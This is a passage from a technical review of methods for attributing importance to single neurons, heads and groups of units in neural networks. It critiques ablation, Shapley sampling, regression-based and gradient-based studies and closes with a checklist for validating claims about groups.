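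The average single loss of 3.1 points and the joint loss of 43.8 mentioned earlier come from another test of the Bloats in the sorting models. Ye calls the joint loss 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the whole group with one average member instead of with the sum of its members' effects. The right ratio depends on how many components Ye removed, which Ye doesn't report for this test.

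Elsewhere Ye describes removing the top two components of each class, which would make the sum 6.2 points and the ratio about 7. But the results for individual seeds suggest that Ye usually removed more than two. The baseline accuracies and joint drops are all whole percentages. If the single drops were too, the average of two would end in .0 or .5, but four seeds have averages of 1.3, 3.6, −1.3 and 2.7. Ye probably removed every Bloat. The ten seeds had 35 Bloat heads, an average of 3.5 per seed, which would make the sum about 11 points and the ratio about 4. The ratio would be even lower if some MLP blocks were also Bloats.

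A joint effect four times the sum is still good evidence that single ablations understated the group's importance, but the seeds differ a great deal:

- The joint drop ranged from 10 to 73 points.
- In two seeds accuracy fell to zero, from 73% and 72%, so the test could not register any further damage.
- In another seed the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop only 14. Two components with that average would have cost 18 points if their effects had added up, so here the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

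Ye infers that the Bloats compensate for one another, but accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because it has the same cut-off that complicated the results for the digit classifier.

### Neurons below the noise floor

Scores for single components can also fail when the effect of removing a component is too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering grade-school maths problems. Mishra scored each component by how much removing it raises the model's loss, which requires choosing the words on which to measure the loss.

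By the time the model writes its final answer, it has usually stated that answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. The loss on the answer was therefore close to zero, and scores based on it carried little information. In the two smaller models, Mishra pruned 12% or 13% of the attention heads. Accuracy was 27.6 points lower in one model and 32.2 points lower in the other when the heads were chosen by their effect on the answer rather than on the reasoning. The parts of a model that work out an answer can score near zero if the score measures only their effect on writing it down.

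Mishra then used the loss on the reasoning to score MLP neurons. One of the smaller models has 250,880 of them. The median effect of a single neuron was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. To find the smallest detectable effect, Mishra made a sham change about the size of a rounding error, which gave a noise floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the median effect.

As a second check, Mishra scored neurons on each half of the data and compared the two rankings, then did the same for groups. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 is what we would expect by chance.

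| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Groups of 100 could do better even if their members had no special connection. If the effects add up, removing 100 neurons has 100 times the average effect of removing one, while the rounding error enters only once. The effect of removing a large enough group will then exceed the rounding error.

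For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. The sum was negative in all 50, which would mean a lower loss, and the joint effect was typically only about a tenth as large in magnitude. Taken at face value, the single effects imply that the average neuron in every group is slightly harmful, yet the joint effects show that most groups are useful. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

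A small error shared by all the measurements would give the same result in a perfectly additive network. In a hypothetical example, each neuron's true effect is +2 × 10⁻⁶ and every measurement is too low by 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the noise floor.

| | True effect | Error | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | +0.000002 | −0.00002 | −0.000018 |
| Sum of 100 single tests | +0.0002 | −0.002 | −0.0018 |
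| One joint test of all 100 | +0.0002 | −0.00002 | +0.00018 |

The sum includes the error 100 times, while the joint test includes it once. Although the neurons in this example neither cooperate nor cancel each other out, the two results have opposite signs and the joint effect is a tenth the size of the sum, much as Mishra found.

Independent random errors would make the sum negative in only about half the groups. To make it negative in all of them, the errors would have to be biased in the same direction, and rounding errors can be. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how a model's logits change when it processes the same text alone or alongside other texts. In bfloat16, the smallest nonzero change in the gap between the top two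 logits was 0.0625, and half of the changes were exactly zero. The errors were not random, because the hardware follows a fixed order of operations for inputs of a given shape. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) likewise describes the rounding errors in two nearly identical passes through a model as correlated. Neither study looked at ablation, so biased rounding errors are only a possible explanation of Mishra's result.

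The scoring method is another possible source of error. Mishra estimated the effects of neurons with attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, and the estimates failed Mishra's own check against real ablations (rank correlation 0.65). Real interactions could also reverse the sign, because the second sum in Xu and colleagues' formula has no counterpart in the single-neuron tests. We can't tell from the reversal alone which of these happened, so it is not yet evidence that the neurons work as a coalition.

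Repeating the single tests with real ablations in a 32-bit format would help settle this. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements, the smallest change in that format was about 65,000 times smaller than in bfloat16. If the sums were still negative, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

Mishra argues that single-neuron attribution is ill-posed at this scale with any estimator. This seems too strong, because the noise floor depends on the number format as well as the model. Mishra also found that removing the top-ranked 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by only 0.007 to 0.085. This suggests that the neuron scores are not pure noise. The ranking evidently picked out an important group, even if it could not put ordinary neurons in order.

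Averaging over all the reasoning text also hides the effects of some neurons. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.1 on only one word in a thousand, its average effect is 10⁻⁴, right at the floor. The six "an" neurons might look negligible in such an average even if Mishra removed them all at once.

### Large and small weights in image classifiers

Some pruning methods delete single weights, often the smallest. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the largest weights reduces accuracy the most in three image classifiers, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They call each weight a "neuron" but warn that setting one to zero removes a single connection, not a whole unit. Their results therefore concern weight size as a score and don't carry over directly to hidden units.

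The group ranked the weights twice, once by size and once by the effect of removing each one alone. The top 10% of the two rankings shared at most slightly over 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The group took this as evidence that large weights are often unimportant.

Noise could produce the same low overlap. The test sets had 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, and removing just one would usually change few or no answers. A ranking based on such changes consists largely of ties and chance differences. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that single-weight effects are close to noise in large networks and consider the overlap most reliable for LeNet-5.

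In one test, weight size was a good guide to the importance of groups of weights, despite the low overlap for single weights. The researchers divided ResNet-18's weights into tenths by size and added the same small constant to every weight in one tenth at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 45.2 points for the largest tenth, 14.7 for the next and 1.3 for the smallest, with the drops shrinking steadily in between. Changing a random tenth lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. The pattern was less regular on the other dataset, Mini-ImageNet.

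The group also set weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy did not recover after they removed the largest tenth of the weights. When they instead removed narrower bands within that tenth, the two ResNets recovered almost fully from losing any band except one near the top 0.1%. They caution that removing the whole top tenth takes away much of a network's capacity, so the failure to recover need not mean that those particular weights were irreplaceable. They report no variance estimates, and the critical band might lie elsewhere in another training run, since the joint effects in Ye's sorting models varied widely between seeds.

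## Attribution methods that score groups of units

Researchers can test every combination of units only when there are very few units. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, which made the exhaustive tests of factual answers possible. Forty units have about 1.1 trillion, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand runs per second. One MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs and 491 billion groups of three. Every practical method therefore skips nearly all combinations and can miss important groups among them.

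*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates Shapley values for attention heads by ignoring interactions among three or more units. The calculation divides the output into "dividends". A group's dividend is its output minus the sum of its smaller subgroups' dividends, and its members share it equally. In the toy network of three substitutes, each unit has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1 (because two units together still produce only 1) and the full group has +1. A unit's exact Shapley value is therefore 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓, but the approximation drops the last term and gives zero. It also gives zero to the three mutually dependent units, because only their full group has a nonzero dividend. The approximation is safe only if interactions among three or more units are weak, which researchers have to check separately.

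### Sampled Shapley values

Sampling makes no assumption about group size. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimate Shapley values for hidden units from random orderings. The procedure amounts to this:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Switch them all off, then restore them one at a time in that order, measuring performance after each step.
3. Credit each unit with the change that follows its return.
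4. Repeat with new orderings and average each unit's credits.

Sampling M orderings of n units takes about M × n measurements instead of 2ⁿ. Each of the three substitutes is restored before the other two in some orderings, so each receives credit. With 1,000 orderings, each would score about 0.33, with a standard error of 0.015.

Dixit's group first scored the neurons in digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons each. In the networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. The 40 were therefore necessary and sufficient for the network's accuracy. Without the penalty, the network still classified half the digits correctly after losing its top 40, so its accuracy depended on more neurons.

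They then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Like the Qwen model, it is a mixture of experts, with eight experts in each of its 32 layers and a router that picks two per layer for each word-piece. Scoring all 256 experts on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities took 1,000 orderings and almost nine days on one graphics processor. At the same speed per measurement, scoring 14,336 neurons would take about 500 days.

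To test the scores, Dixit and colleagues removed experts and gave the model school maths problems, on which its original accuracy was about 65%. Removing the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic reduced accuracy to zero. Removing the 70 that contributed least lowered it by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. They suggest that some of the 70 may be redundant. But the router may also have rarely chosen these experts for the problems, in which case the result doesn't show that other experts could do their work. Removing 40 random experts would also have been a useful comparison, because losing almost a sixth of the total might do serious damage whatever their scores.

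Random removal also creates combinations of experts that the router would never choose. *SHAPE* (2026) addresses this with a Shapley-style approximation designed for the combinations that routing produces.

Shapley values can understate the importance of units that can replace each other if a network tolerates little damage. Suppose a large network works only when at least 90% of its units are present. When units are restored in random order, an indispensable unit earns credit only if it returns in the last tenth of the ordering, so its score is 0.1. If two units can replace each other, one of them earns credit only when both return in the last tenth. This happens in 1% of orderings, so each scores 0.005, one twentieth of the indispensable unit's score. A researcher who kept only high-scoring units would probably discard both. Dixit's group acknowledge that individual scores cannot reveal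 overlapping functions, and propose measuring interactions between pairs as well.

### Models fitted to random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, removed many random groups of units and looked for the set of scores that best predicted all the results. Their method, COAR, predicts the output after a removal as

ŷ = b + the sum of wᵢ over the units that remain

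and finds the constant b and the scores wᵢ by linear regression. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, they removed a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times. The output was the margin between the logit of the right class and that of its strongest rival.

On new random groups, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for sums of single-ablation effects. Removing eight filters chosen using COAR's scores cut accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. But the predictions explain only about 42% of the variance in the margins. The rest could come from interactions, which a sum cannot represent, or from errors in estimating so many scores.

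COAR measures a unit's effect in networks that are missing about 5% of their other units. If two units are perfect substitutes, each matters only when the other is missing, so each would score 0.05. With three substitutes, each would score 0.05² = 0.0025, and all three would be missing together in only about 12 of the 100,000 runs. Adding the three scores, COAR would predict a loss of 0.0075 from removing all three, when the true loss is 1. Removing more units per run would make such groups easier to detect, but would also move the network further from its normal state.

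*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) replaced the linear model with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can represent a condition such as "A and B are both missing". ProxySPEX fits the trees to the results of random removals, then extracts a coefficient for each important group. Butler and colleagues found in two tasks that strong interactions in a large group usually came with strong interactions in its subgroups, and the method relies on this pattern.

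Both toy networks fit this pattern. With random removals, every unit, pair and triple has a coefficient of magnitude 1/8. The pairs' coefficients are −1/8 for the substitutes and +1/8 for the mutually dependent units, so ProxySPEX can distinguish the two networks even though their Shapley values are the same. Most tests of ProxySPEX removed input words or image patches. In a case study of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it could prune more heads than a linear model could.

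How a method weights combinations of units matters more as groups grow. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also fits a regression model to sampled combinations, and covers both Shapley and Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values give every combination equal weight. If ten units are perfect substitutes, each has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, because a unit changes the output only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in one of 512 combinations.

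Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) object in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* that many such methods assume additive effects. They estimate interactions among pairs and triples of input particles in a physics classifier by fitting a smooth model to the effects of small disturbances and taking its derivatives. This method would miss the three substitutes if applied to hidden units, because the output stays at 1 when any of their activations changes slightly.

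### Coalitions built from pairs

In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2026) divide a layer's neurons into groups by measuring how pairs interact. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to score passages against search queries, changing only the MLP blocks in layers 7 to 14. One version estimated a passage's relevance, and two others calculated simpler quantities, such as the share of the query's words that appear in the passage.

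Their main pair score, φ(i, j), is the same interaction used earlier for the toy networks, the effect of ablating both neurons minus the effects of ablating each one alone. In this study, ablating a neuron means restoring its weights from before fine-tuning. To save time, they estimated φ from second derivatives. They also tried a score that requires no ablation and is high when two neurons activate together but have dissimilar outgoing weights.

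The method borrows from hedonic games, an economic model in which players care only about who else is in their group. A neuron's "utility" in group S is its average pair score with its three best partners there:

uᵢ(S) = ⅓ × the sum of φ(i, j) over the three best partners j in S

The algorithm samples 800,000 groups of two to ten neurons. For each neuron, it finds the sampled group with the highest utility and links the neuron to its three best partners in that group. It then sets aside a group of neurons that link only to one another and repeats the process on the rest. The final groups can have more than ten members, and each layer had one with over 150. The algorithm took 280 minutes on four GPUs with the ablation-based score and 90 minutes with the other score.

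The table shows results averaged over three models and three tasks. The last column is the sum of the pair interactions in a group divided by the sum of its single-unit effects.

| How the groups were built | Mean pair interaction | Interactions ÷ single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions, ablation-based score | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Coalitions, score without ablation | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Random groups | 0.00 | 0.48 |
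| Hierarchical clustering | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| K-means clustering | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Random groups did better than both kinds of clustering, and the method's gains over them are about 0.13 and 0.38. The paper reports gains of 0.29 and 0.49 over the strongest baseline, but those are gains over k-means. The method also has a built-in advantage on these measures, since it selects groups by nearly the same quantity they measure.

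The removal test is better evidence. For the relevance task, Chowdhury and colleagues measured ranking quality on new queries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating a coalition lowered it by 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for a cluster and 0.01 to 0.02 for a random group. The random groups had the same range of sizes as the coalitions, so size does not explain the difference. A stricter test would compare the coalitions with equally large groups of the neurons that have the greatest single effects. Ablating those groups might lower ranking quality just as much, in which case the pair scores would have added little.

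It is also unclear what kind of groups the method finds. The paper interprets a positive φ as cooperation, in which two neurons produce something neither could produce alone. But in removal experiments, a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects usually indicates that the units are substitutes. Each pair of the three mutually dependent toy units has φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the method would tend to separate them. An appendix gives the formula with the opposite sign, although its verbal explanation matches the main text.

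Another problem is that Chowdhury's group calculated the output from the residual stream immediately after the neurons' own layer. As described, this output is a linear readout of that layer's neurons, so every φ should be exactly zero. The reported interactions are not zero, which suggests that the calculation also included a nonlinear step, such as normalisation.

### When a gradient ranking is enough

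Gradient methods score every neuron separately, but researchers can still test the top-ranked neurons as a group. Arora and colleagues did this in their study of subject-verb agreement. Their output m was the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms. A group of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and the group of about 200 mentioned earlier came close to a perfect score on two tests:

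- Faithfulness = [m(only the group intact) − m(none intact)] / [m(all intact) − m(none intact)]
- Completeness = [m(only the group ablated) − m(none intact)] / [m(all intact) − m(none intact)]

A perfect group scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The completeness test can detect neurons outside the group that could take over its role. If there are such neurons, the model would still give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one after the group's removal, and the score would stay above zero.

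A gradient ranking can find a redundant group if saturation affects all the competing units equally. Suppose several neurons add to the log-odds of a word that already has a probability of 0.99. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which shrinks the score of every neuron that acts through the log-odds about a hundredfold but leaves their order on that prompt the same. Using the log-odds as the output, or a difference between logits as Arora's group did, avoids the reduction.

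The ranking fails when saturation affects only one group. If the three substitutes feed a later unit that has reached its maximum, their gradients are zero while unrelated units still have nonzero gradients. Integrated gradients can help because they include points on the path before saturation, but a small number of steps can miss a short rise in the output. Suppose ten units must all be active, and the output rises only in the last tenth of the path. Li and Subramani use five steps, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of the way. The gradient would be zero at each of these points, so all ten units would score zero.

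Arora's group got their best results with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. During that pass, RelP treats an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number, its current output divided by its current input. For the three substitutes, the input is 3 and the output is 1, so each unit scores 1/3 even though the true gradient is zero. These scores depend on how the network computes the ceiling. If it computed the same output as 1 − ReLU(1 − sum), each unit would score zero. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on where a head attends.

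The table applies each method to the two toy networks of three units, assuming perfect sampling.

| Method | Cost for n units | Score of substitutes | Score of dependent units | Groups it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | n + 1 runs | 0 | 1 | Substitutes |
| Shapley values, M orderings | about M × n runs | 1/3 | 1/3 | Substitutes in a fragile network |
| COAR, 5% removed | 100,000 runs for 22,720 filters | 0.0025 | 0.90 | Three or more substitutes |
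| ProxySPEX, pair coefficient | 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs | −1/8 | +1/8 | Groups whose subgroups barely interact |
| Pair score φ, exact ablation | about n²/2 runs | 0 | −1 | Three or more substitutes; dependent units |
| Gradient times activation | 1 backward pass | 0 | 1 | Saturated groups |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 backward passes | 0.4 | 0.2 | Groups that matter only on a short part of the path |
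| RelP | 1 backward pass | 1/3 or 0 | 1 | Units that redirect attention |

### Necessary for a task, or for every task

A group can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani tested groups for both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, choosing between two names and answering science questions. For each prompt, they selected the top-scoring 10% of units. A task's group consisted of the units selected on at least half of its prompts.

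Necessity is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its group of units than from removing a matched random group, as a share of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own group than from removing another task's group, averaged over the other tasks. Reuse is the share of the units selected for one prompt that belong to the task's group.

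| Units and scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Median reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

The groups of heads and MLP blocks identified with integrated gradients were necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. Removing another task's group did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. This test would reveal general-purpose components, which could be mistaken for part of a particular skill if the groups were compared only with random ones.

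The neuron groups were much more specific, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical prompt. So a claim about how a model adds numbers in general concerns a very different set of neurons from a claim about how it solves one particular sum.

In the task with two names, removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a similar result in Gemma-2-2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between prompts. Part of the difference may be due to the number of features removed, because a prompt's own set had over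 1,000.

The scoring method also changed which neurons were in a group. For the same task, the groups from integrated gradients and RelP shared on average only 16% of their combined members, yet both were about equally necessary, so passing a test of necessity does not show that a group is the only one that would pass.

### How the replacement value changes the result

Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. For neurons, average necessity stayed at 0.49 with integrated gradients and fell from 0.50 to 0.45 with RelP. The specificity gaps grew to 36.1 and 30.7 points. The conclusions about groups therefore held under both kinds of ablation.

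Scores for single components are more sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses gradient descent to find the constant that increases the loss least when it replaces a component's activation. For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming Mary or John, this raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling.

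The paper distinguishes two sources of damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while "spoofing" inserts a value that misleads later layers. The best constant deletes as much information as the other replacements, so the paper attributes all the extra damage they cause to spoofing. On that reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the effect of zero ablation on the median component.

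The choice of replacement value also changes the ranking. The paper compared each method's ranking with the one obtained by substituting activations from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for the best constant. Li and Subramani's group results may be steadier because they compare removals that use the same kind of replacement, so some of the spoofing damage cancels out. A better constant does not solve the problem of substitutes, because removing any one of them already causes no drop in performance.

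### Checks for a claim about a unit or group

Each of the methods above can produce a wrong group. The following checks catch different errors, and the early ones reduce the number of units that the later, more demanding ones must test.

1. Score the units by contribution, using an output that does not saturate, such as a difference between logits. This catches the error of crediting a unit because its activation changed a lot, even though its outgoing weight is small. Keep the low-scoring units as candidates, because they may matter together.

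2. Remove the units cumulatively, from the highest score down, and measure the output after each removal. This catches the error of dismissing units because the network can spare any one of them. Repeat the test in other orders, or the last substitute removed will get all the credit. Then try patching the group as well. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both tests because other components can preserve a behaviour after ablation, and because a successful patch does not prove that the group is sufficient while the rest of the model is still running.

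3. Compare the group with random groups of the same size, from the same layers and with the same kinds of unit. This catches the error of mistaking general damage for a specific role. If the group does more damage than all of 99 random groups, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%, provided that the researcher chose the group on different data. Groups found for other tasks are a stricter comparison, because they also expose general-purpose units.

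4. Repeat the removal with values resampled from inputs that differ only in the property under study. This catches constant signals, such as those of the neurons that seemed to store capital cities, and reduces the damage that unnatural values cause. If the effect disappears, the units may still be necessary, but they probably do not carry the information in question.

5. Search for disjoint alternatives by excluding the group's members and looking for another set with the same effect. This catches the error of calling one sufficient group the only mechanism. A second search should start with the group already removed, as in Conditional Co-Ablation, to find backups that score low in the intact network.

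6. Test the group on new inputs, including reworded prompts and examples that played no part in the selection. This catches groups that reflect noise or the details of a few prompts. For a claim about a kind of network, and not just one trained model, repeat the whole procedure on networks trained from other random starting points. The same neuron number need not have the same role in each, so compare what the groups do instead of which units they contain.
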